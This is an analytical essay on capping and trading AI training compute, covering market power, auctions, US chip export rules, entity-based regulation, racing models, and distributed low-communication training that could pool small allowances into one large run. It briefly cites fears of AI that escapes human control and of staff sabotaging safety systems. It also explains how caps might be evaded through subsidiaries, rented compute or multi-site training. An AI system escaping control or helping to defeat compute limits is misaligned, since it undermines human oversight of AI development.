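Larger training runs may stop being worth their cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that in late 2024 companies reportedly found that scaling up pretraining no longer brought sufficient returns. Many people took the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as confirmation. The article argued that the race to scale up was not over, and the later fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests it was right. Even if a leader saw no point in a record-breaking run, it might still buy compute for experiments, so a leader with 60 units would not necessarily carry out a 60-unit run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses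 the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to suggest that small developers also use most of their research compute for experiments.

Followers can also copy leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI asked whether ingenuity could make up for a gap of that size. Copying a leader's methods doesn't help much, because leaders copy too, and some methods work best in large runs. Training on a leader's answers helps more, but small models learn only part of what the larger one can do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this kind of copying can shrink a tenfold compute gap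 by a factor of several, but not close it.

How copying affects trade depends on what the followers want. If copying makes each follower's compute five times as productive and they keep looking for further gains, the leader ends up with only 23 of the 100 units under the k²A rule. If they only want to match the leader, they can do so with less compute and sell the rest. In both cases, copying reduces the leader's reward by shortening its lead. In October 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

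Frontier developers would also have to outbid everyone else who uses AI compute. At the end of 2025, the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operational total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose which posts and adverts people see. These systems earn a lot of money, so their owners would bid for allowances too if the cap covered them.

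Serving customers also competes with training for compute inside each company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing only three- to fourfold. Leading developers may still buy allowances, since many of the customers want their models, but this gap gives them a good reason to use the allowances for inference.

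States may refuse to sell at any commercial price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the countries that host AI data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. A government that agrees would value allowances for more than the income they bring. If one of the four sellers in the example keeps its 20 units, the leader ends up with 53 units instead of 60, and the price rises by 6%. The effect would be much larger if the country that refused held a large share. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States.

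A government can also influence trade without banning it. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, points out that a country could raise the world price of carbon allowances by taxing their export, and could defend the tax by spending the revenue on clean technology. An export tax would work the same way for compute allowances.

### A trader large enough to move the price

The calculations so far assume that developers take the price as given. But a leader that wants to buy two-fifths of all the allowances will notice that its own purchases push the price up. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled this with one dominant firm and many small ones that take the price as given. If the dominant firm starts with w allowances and ends with x, it does best when

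k/(2√x) = p + (x − w)p′

where p′ is the rise in price caused by buying one more allowance. The last term is the extra amount it pays on all the other allowances it buys. A buyer therefore stops early to keep the price down. For a firm that starts with more than it needs, x − w is negative, and it holds back sales to keep the price up. The term disappears only if the regulator happens to give the firm exactly the number it would choose to use.

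Applied to the five developers, with the four smaller ones taking the price as given, the model gives these results.

| Leader's position | Starts with | Ends with | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the price as given | Any amount | 60 | 0.158 |
| Dominant buyer | 20 | 48 | 0.139 |
| Starts with its competitive amount | 60 | 60 | 0.158 |
| Dominant seller | 90 | 75 | 0.201 |

The dominant buyer raises its profit from the trade by about a quarter by buying 28 units instead of 40, which leaves compute less concentrated. The dominant seller ends up with 75 units, more than it would hold in a competitive market. So the independence property fails, and the initial allocation affects who ends up with the compute. Grandfathering would give a large initial share to a leader that already uses most of the compute, and market power would then help the leader keep that share.

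Hahn's model has only one dominant firm, whereas a market for training compute might have five or six large traders and few small ones. In his doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981), Hahn also analysed two dominant firms. The results can resemble those for one firm when both are buyers or both are sellers, but he could not determine what happens when one sells to the other. Montero shows that the usual extension of the model to several large firms works badly when there are almost no small firms. In one of his examples, it predicts virtually no trade between two large firms, although they could halve their combined costs by bargaining. He describes a later model by Malueg and Yates in which every trader is large and significant trade still takes place, though less than would be efficient. Frontier developers might well negotiate a few big contracts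 instead of trading on an exchange, and theory is little help in predicting the terms they would reach.

Letting firms save allowances for later (banking) would weaken a dominant buyer more than a dominant seller, because small holders who expect a large buyer to return for more wait for a higher price. Montero gives a numerical example, based on his work with Matti Liski, in which a firm that starts with no saved allowances lowers the initial price by only about 4%, while a firm that starts with all of them raises it by 55%. A leader that had to buy bankable compute allowances would therefore struggle to keep the price down, and would probably end up closer to 60 units than to 48.

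### Buying allowances to hold back rivals

Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, point out that when firms compete for customers as well as allowances, a large firm may buy more allowances than it needs, or sell fewer, because a higher allowance price raises its rivals' costs.

For the dominant buyer in the example, this motive works against the wish to keep the price low. Suppose the leader loses 50 cents of business for every dollar the four followers earn. The two motives then cancel out, and the leader gets 60 units, as in a competitive market. If it loses 80 cents for every dollar they earn, it gets 66 units.

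Montero doubts that this changes trade much in practice. In his numerical model, the large firm also cuts its own production to raise the price of its product. That leaves it with spare allowances to sell, and the amount of trade is the same as if it had no power over the product's price. He does cite Kolstad and Wolak, who argue that Californian electricity companies used the market in nitrogen oxide allowances to strengthen their control over electricity prices. But he calls the evidence on market power in allowance trading scant, even though four firms received 43% of the sulphur allowances for 1995 to 1999.

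The offset in Montero's model may be weaker for AI. An electricity company can profit by producing less, but a developer racing to build the best model has little reason to shrink its own training run. Compute is also harder to replace than a pollution allowance, since a power station short of allowances can install a filter or buy cleaner fuel. With a handful of buyers, each could see which rivals a large purchase would hurt. Those rivals would see this too and might refuse to sell unless the trade was anonymous.

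### Who buys and rents compute today

Nobody can observe a capped market for compute, but companies already buy chips and rent them to one another. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates are in millions of H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work.

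| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Compute was much less concentrated among the five developers than in a split of 60 units to 10. OpenAI had 28% of their total and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If the square-root rule explained the whole difference, OpenAI's k would be only about 1.7 times SpaceXAI's.

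The trend fits the prediction better. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies kept growing that much faster than the world, their combined share would double in two and a half years. Anthropic's compute grew even faster than OpenAI's, from about 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The two companies were probably also the main cause of a roughly 30% rise in hourly chip rental prices in early 2026, which suggests that a few large buyers can already raise prices across the market.

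The closest match to the example is Anthropic's agreement in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models. Epoch AI puts the site at 276,000 H100 equivalents, or about 45% of what SpaceX's own developers had used five months earlier. Anthropic soon rented more. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the monthly payments in two filings, which were $1.25 billion in SpaceX's June prospectus and about $3.1 billion, once SpaceX delivers everything, in Anthropic's October filing. By the third quarter, Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). So a developer with fewer customers sold compute to one with more, even though they compete.

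The companies that own the most AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. The bank Nomura estimates that SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since the middle of 2026 (凤凰网, *Anthropic要跑？*, 2026), yet SpaceX is looking for more companies to rent its compute.

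This evidence is only suggestive, mainly because total supply is still growing. SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 while expanding its newer site, Colossus 2. Under a cap, each allowance it sold would reduce the computing it could do itself, so it might decide not to sell to a rival. Either side can also end the contract by giving 90 days' notice from early 2027. The figures cover all uses of compute, so they don't show that leaders are buying it for larger training runs. OpenAI, for example, divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.

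A cap would also raise the price of compute, which could change who buys it. If the price doubles, a use with a β of 0.5 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one with a β of 0.2 shrinks only to about 42%. A tight cap could therefore move compute away from frontier training if returns diminish more slowly for training than for uses such as choosing adverts.

### The largest buyer in a carbon market

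A few companies can also end up with a large share of carbon allowances. The largest buyer might be a power company with old coal plants that are expensive to clean up. Its purchases let it burn more coal, but each tonne it emits does no more harm than a tonne from anyone else. If it used its market power to hold the allowance price down, it would emit less and other firms would emit more. Cutting emissions would cost more in total, but the climate would be no worse off.

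Buying more compute this year may make next year's compute more valuable to a developer, because it can use the extra compute to build a better model, attract more customers and speed up its own research, all of which raise its k. Burning coal this year doesn't make next year's coal more valuable to a company. Suppose next year's k is proportional to this year's compute raised to the power γ. By the square-root rule, a sixfold gap in compute stays sixfold if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0.6, the gap grows to 8.6-fold after one year and 13-fold after two, while at 0.4 it shrinks to 4.2-fold and then 3.1-fold. Nobody has measured γ for AI, though it would be lower if followers could copy leaders cheaply.

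## Does it matter which company or country buys the compute?

In the five-developer example, the leader bought most of the compute because it could earn the most from it, and the risk depended on the size of its runs. The leader's name and nationality made no difference. A buyer's identity can be ignored in a carbon market, but governments that control exports of AI chips already treat buyers very differently even when they offer the same price.

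### Four reasons to care about the buyer

One developer may be more careful than another. Suppose a 60-unit training run has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident at a careful developer and a 4% chance at a careless one. If the careless developer buys the units instead, the risk quadruples, even though total compute and the size of the largest run stay the same.

Buyers also want compute for different purposes. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new chip controls in January 2025, it named the uses it feared, including chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. A buyer's purpose is hard to determine because the same chips can serve any of these uses, or none of them, and the buyer can change its mind after the sale.

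A well-meaning developer may have poor security. A thief who copies its finished model gets the product of a 60-unit training run without holding an allowance. Stolen methods also help, since an algorithm that triples efficiency has the same effect as tripling the thief's compute.

Finally, compute may give its holder power over others, even if nothing leaks or goes wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could set technical standards that limit what regulators can do, or cut weaker states off from compute and models during a dispute.

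A buyer that does well by one of these criteria may do badly by another. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, recommends that developers make all their AI research public. Outsiders could then check the arguments that a model is safe, but developers could no longer keep their algorithms secret from foreign spies.

### Auctions in which the losers care who wins

Most auction theory assumes that a losing bidder doesn't care who won. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) drops that assumption. It opens with the case of Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that someone else would buy them. Ukraine agreed to dismantle them, and both countries paid it. American aid in 1994 alone included $350 million towards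 the dismantling and another $350 million in economic support.

In their model, a seller has one object that it cannot divide. Buyer i gains πᵢ from owning it, and each other party j then loses αᵢⱼ. The price only moves money from buyer to seller, so a sale to i is worth

πᵢ − (αᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₙ)

to everyone together, where the sum leaves out i itself. The best holder is the buyer for whom this is largest. If it is negative for every buyer, the seller should keep the object.

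Suppose the object is a block of compute allowances and the figures are in billions of dollars. A and B are developers, and C is a country that has no use for the allowances but would suffer if the wrong developer got them.

| Winner | Winner's gain | Loss to the other developer | Loss to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

B is the better holder, but A wins an ordinary auction. A will pay up to 11, which is its gain of 10 plus the 1 it would lose if B won. B will pay up to 10. Neither bid reflects the 6 that C loses if A wins.

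C could bid for the allowances itself and leave them unused, but it would pay at most 6. It does better by adding to B's bid. Slightly more than 1 is enough to beat A, and C would pay up to 5, because it loses 5 less if B wins than if A wins.

A seller can collect all of that. In the most profitable sale, as Jehiel and colleagues show, B buys the allowances for 10 and C pays 5 just to keep A from getting them, so the seller receives 15 instead of 10. C agrees because the seller will otherwise sell to A.

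Now suppose both developers are more dangerous, and C would lose 20 if A won and 12 if B won. Every sale now does more harm than good. The seller earns most by keeping the allowances and charging each party what it would lose from its worst outcome, which is roughly what Ukraine did. A pays 1, B pays 2 and C pays 20, for a total of 23, compared with 18 if the seller sold to B.

The outcome is efficient in both cases, but the seller earns more when the buyers are more dangerous. In a market for compute, anyone with spare allowances could profit by threatening to sell to the developer that other people fear most. Ukraine's deal removed the missiles permanently, but a regulator issues new allowances every year, so the bystanders might have to pay every year. A law that bars A from buying removes the threat, so C would pay nothing in the first version of the example.

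The losses in the model also include ordinary business losses. One of the paper's examples is a patent that lets a firm undercut its rivals, which hurts the rivals but may well help their customers. A large developer might likewise pay to keep compute from a careful newcomer, so a buyer's willingness to pay to block a sale is poor evidence that the sale is dangerous.

### Why the buyers cannot be asked

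The example assumes that everyone knows how much harm each buyer would do. Jehiel and colleagues also consider the more realistic case in which only the buyer knows. They prove that the seller can then make a buyer's chance of winning depend on its reported gain, but not on its reported harm. The harm falls on others, so a buyer would report whatever level of harm gave it the best chance of winning.

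The seller has to rely on averages instead. Suppose every buyer would gain 10 units of benefit, half would cause no harm, and the other half would cause 16 units of harm. The average harm is 8, so the seller sells to everyone, even though half of the sales do more harm than good. If the dangerous half would cause 30 units of harm, the average is 15 and the seller turns everyone away, including the harmless buyers.

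The best economic argument for checking buyers before a sale is that a regulator can learn things no auction would reveal, by inspecting a developer's security or tracing its owners.

None of this is necessary with carbon dioxide. If a Polish power station outbids a Spanish one for an allowance, a low-lying island is no worse off than if the Spanish plant had won. The island may want a lower cap, or may buy allowances and leave them unused, but it has no reason to pay to keep them from one plant rather than the other. In terms of the table, the loss to C is the same in both rows. A power station's competitors may still care who gets the allowance.

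### Country limits and customer checks

The closest thing so far to a system of national compute allowances was the American AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out a week before President Biden left office. The Framework divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Every other country had an allocation, and BIS would normally approve licences until it was used up, then refuse them.

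The standard allocation was equivalent to 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through the end of 2027, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That is about 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the allocation. A company from one of these countries that met strict security conditions could also apply for its own larger allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

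The Framework also limited where trusted companies could put their advanced chips. To get a general authorisation, an American company had to keep at least half of them in the United States and three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined, with no more than 7% in any other single country. These limits concerned security and national power, and had little to do with how carefully anyone trained models. CSIS describes the aim as keeping the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

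The American rules on chip exports show what happens when a government sorts buyers into groups, although they did not create a market, because each transfer of chips between countries required American authorisation. India, Israel and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen. So were Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members and strong supporters of American security policy. CSIS expected resentment, and warned that such countries might turn to open-source models or gradually build an alternative to American technology.

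The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, but it continued to distinguish between buyers. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. BIS now reviews each application separately. Among other conditions, a seller may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

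BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closed this large gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Sellers and data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

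The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction. Neighbouring data centres in Johor, Malaysia, may therefore face different rules if their parent companies are based in different countries.

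A market in compute allowances would need similar checks on ownership and renting if it distinguished between buyers. Otherwise a barred company could buy allowances through a subsidiary, or rent compute from someone who already had them. The American rules also suggest that holding such allowances for several years would be risky. Within two years, the US government set country limits, abandoned them, relaxed restrictions on sales to China and tightened those on remote access. An allowance that only approved buyers may use would lose value whenever the list of those buyers shrank.

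### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Export controls depend on the buyer's nationality. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating each developer as a whole. The law would cover companies whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a threshold, instead of models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change too quickly for lawmakers to regulate one by one.

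One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's arguments is that a model's training compute has become a poor guide to its danger. California's SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, failed in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

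They also doubt that regulators can define training compute well enough. It is unclear whether the definition should include compute used to produce synthetic data or to run experiments that didn't improve the model. If a model keeps learning after release, it is also unclear whether all its later use counts as training. A company could choose the interpretations that keep it below the threshold. And if a covered model invents a better training method, the law may or may not need to cover a smaller model that uses it.

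Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing research secrets, are not tied to a particular model. A duty on the company can cover these dangers even when it is not doing a large training run.

Later evidence has mostly supported them. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at that level would miss those models, but any plausible spending threshold would cover Anthropic. In an allowance market, a developer would also be covered as soon as it made a large purchase, before it trained anything.

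But a spending threshold only identifies companies that deserve attention, without ranking them, and it imposes the same duties on careful and careless companies of the same size. It would also miss a small developer of specialised models, such as models that design toxic molecules. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend their proposal for frontier systems and accept that narrow systems may need other rules.

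### The case for fewer developers

Even if every developer were equally careful, a sale might matter because it changes how many of them are near the frontier. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution s from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

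A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. Let s be the leader's level of care, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. If it instead wins by being less careful than the leader by more than Δ, it gets just under s − Δ. The leader can therefore set s as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners.

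With e = 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of s = 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Extra teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. The increase is important, though the percentages themselves mean little. If capability follows compute, a sale that puts one developer far ahead lets it take more care without losing the race.

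Another argument for having few developers is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. Suppose five developers each decide whether a certain kind of model is safe to release. It is unsafe, but each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer. Unlike an accident, such a release can happen even if every company carries out its plans perfectly.

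### The case for more

Both arguments assume that developers act alone. If the five agreed to release a model only when at least three of them thought it safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a wrong release would fall to 0.9%, far less than with one developer. Having more developers therefore reduces the risk if release requires a majority, even though it adds risk when any one of them can go ahead alone. In practice, the developers use similar tests and hire from the same universities, so their mistakes would not be fully independent.

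The race model also assumes that a leader uses its whole lead to be cautious, but the AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the current race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the risk. If the winner did control its AI, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months.

This fear is behind Plan A's aim of letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The plan tries to avoid a race among them through an international agreement and open research, so that reducing the pressure to hurry doesn't mean losing the protection of having many companies. As a nearer-term step, the AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the AI a company's staff can use and the AI it offers everyone else. Otherwise, a company might have a great deal of power without an unusually large share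 of the compute.

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The paper argues that mid-sized countries can build frontier models only by working together. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) worries that a few organisations' incentives are concentrating power in a way nobody designed. Universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI but have little access to the systems that use them.

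The right number of developers depends on whether reckless decisions are a greater danger than having too few developers to check or resist the leader, and on whether developers can make binding agreements. If they cannot, going from five developers to two may reduce the number of reckless decisions, but it leaves only one other developer able to check the leader's work or resist the leader. A sale of allowances affects both dangers, but the allowance price doesn't reflect them.

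### Disagreement about who is safe

If a regulator let only the safest developers buy extra compute, Anthropic would expect to qualify. It has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming regardless of what it does, so it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. On that view, the world becomes safer when a less careful rival sells compute to Anthropic.

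*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, takes the opposite view and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

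The statement's signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction from AI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views probably couldn't agree on which developer should have the compute instead, and the statement doesn't name one. Its preamble describes Anthropic's rivals as part of the same race.

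Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic listed its shares the day after the statement appeared, and it benefits from a reputation for safety. Some signatories founded or run other AI companies. A regulator could check some of the accusations, for instance by comparing old and new versions of Anthropic's pledges. But a company that has weakened its pledges may still be safer than its competitors. A regulator also couldn't calculate accident rates for frontier developers the way an insurer does for drivers, because there is no record of disasters to use.

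### What a blind rule protects against

An official who can approve or refuse buyers can grant a valuable favour. Favouritism does less harm in a carbon market, where a legislature that gives its friends free allowances costs other people money but barely changes emissions. In a compute market, it could decide who builds the most powerful AI. If allowances added only a tenth to Anthropic's compute bill, they would cost the company about $1 billion a quarter, and every large developer would have a strong reason to lobby the official who controlled them.

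A rule that ignores who the buyer is gives officials fewer favours to sell. It also prevents a government from using safety as an excuse to deny compute to a company that has criticised it. However, the rule still favours some buyers over others, because the allowances go to the highest bidder.

A regulator could limit any one buyer's power without judging how careful that buyer is, for example by barring anyone from holding more than 30% of the allowances. In the five-developer example, the leader could then buy 10 units instead of 40. The limit would have to count subsidiaries and rented compute together, as the American chip rules now try to do.

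Regulators can check some of the other concerns about a buyer with less guesswork than others. Security is the easiest to test, because a regulator can hire experts to try to break in and can hold every buyer to the same standard. Ownership can often be traced through records, though companies can hide it. Outsiders can see only part of a developer's safety practice and cannot observe its future intentions. A regulator that wants to check buyers without favouring any of them would do best to start with security and ownership, and to publish the standard before anyone applies.

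## Can many small allowances be combined into one large training run?

A limit on any one buyer's share of the allowances restrains the largest training run only if holders train separately. Suppose the five developers keep their 20 units each. If they train one model together, they can carry out a 100-unit run, larger than the 60-unit run the leader could manage after buying from the other four.

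### Pooling on paper and pooling chips

In legal pooling, one holder buys or borrows the right to compute from others. Technical pooling links chips at several sites to train one model. Either can happen without the other. A developer that buys 40 units and uses them in its own data centre has pooled only legally. The five developers who train one model together have pooled only technically, because each surrenders its own allowances for its own chips and the register still lists five holders with 20 units each.

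A compute regulator may have to check whether allowances were combined in one training run, because the same 100 units of compute can produce five similar models or one that is more capable than any of them. One holder can gather carbon allowances too, but a carbon regulator never has to check whether two tonnes came from the same source, because only the number of tonnes matters to the climate.

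Trade makes legal pooling easy. Technical pooling depends on how much the chips have to communicate.

### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model in synchronised steps. At each step, every chip processes different examples and calculates a gradient, which lists how to adjust each of the model's parameters to reduce the error on those examples. The chips then average their gradients and update the model. Reddy (2026) writes in *A Link Budget for Learning* that developers normally keep a run inside one data centre because the chips exchange gradients so constantly.

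Suppose a model has P parameters, each number in the gradient takes b bits, and training takes N steps. If sites exchange their results once every H steps, each site has to send and receive about

2 × P × b × N/H

bits over the whole run. In ordinary training, H is 1. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps to train. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a site with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would need about 8 days for each exchange, at 32 bits per number. The whole run would take more than 5,000 years.

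### Training apart and synchronising at intervals

The simplest way to shrink that figure is to raise H. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this with DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps on its share of the data, then sends only the total change in each parameter since the last synchronisation. The average of all the sites' changes updates the shared model, and every site starts again from the new version.

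For DeepSeek-V3, the saving would be as follows.

| Arrangement | Time spent communicating |
|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 32 bits per number | 5,300 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 11 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits per number | 16 months |
| The same, over a link of 1 gigabit per second | 29 days |

These calculations cover only traffic and do not show that the resulting model would be good. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested quality on a small model with 150 million parameters. Eight groups of chips trained for 64,000 steps and synchronised only 128 times. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute (lower perplexity means better prediction). Increasing the interval between synchronisations from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

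A replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), found almost the same final quality as ordinary training, with perplexities of 13.73 and 13.68. But halfway through, after 44,000 steps, the model trained by eight groups was significantly worse than the ordinary one. Adding groups improved the final result but did not speed up early training.

Newer versions send one piece of the model at a time while the chips keep calculating, so a site rarely has to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in simulations this reduced the bandwidth needed across eight data centres from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a separate comparison, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

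The sites can differ, and some can take part for only some of the run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) combined two generations of Google's chips in one run and let the shared model update without waiting for the slowest chips. In another experiment, four groups of chips worked all the time and up to twelve more joined at intervals, as if they were idle only at night. The run finished in 62% of the usual time with the same total compute and no clear loss of quality. The model had 2 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. If the result holds for larger models, a developer could borrow other companies' chips and allowances for a few hours at a time and use them all in one run.

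### What it costs to train apart

Copies of a model trained at separate sites diverge between synchronisations, and averaging their changes loses some of what each has learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect. With eight sites, the model's error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two sites, the larger model's error was very slightly lower than in ordinary training.

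Reducing error by even 1% can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If the requirement grows by the same factor with every eightfold increase in sites, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site. The table applies this rule to 100 units of compute divided equally among the sites.

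| Number of sites | Units at each site | Equivalent run at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 73 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 17 |

By this estimate, the five developers' joint run would match a 73-unit run in one place, so pooling would still take them further than the leader could get by buying 40 units. A hundred holders with one unit each could match a 41-unit run. The lower rows are guesses, because the rule extends results from at most eight sites to thousands. They may be too pessimistic, since the penalty shrinks as models grow, but they leave out any harm from compressing the messages. Reddy simulated training over long-distance fibre and could narrow the requirement only to between 1 and 5 bits per number, and nobody knows how many bits a large model needs late in training.

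### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet with published details, which produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did. About 17 contributed to a typical round, each with eight or more of Nvidia's B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, then synchronised for 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections, so their chips were training about 94.5% of the time. To keep the messages small, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, at 2 bits each.

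Developers of such runs do not always publish total compute, but it is commonly approximated as six FLOP per parameter per token. The last column compares the result with Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
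| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |

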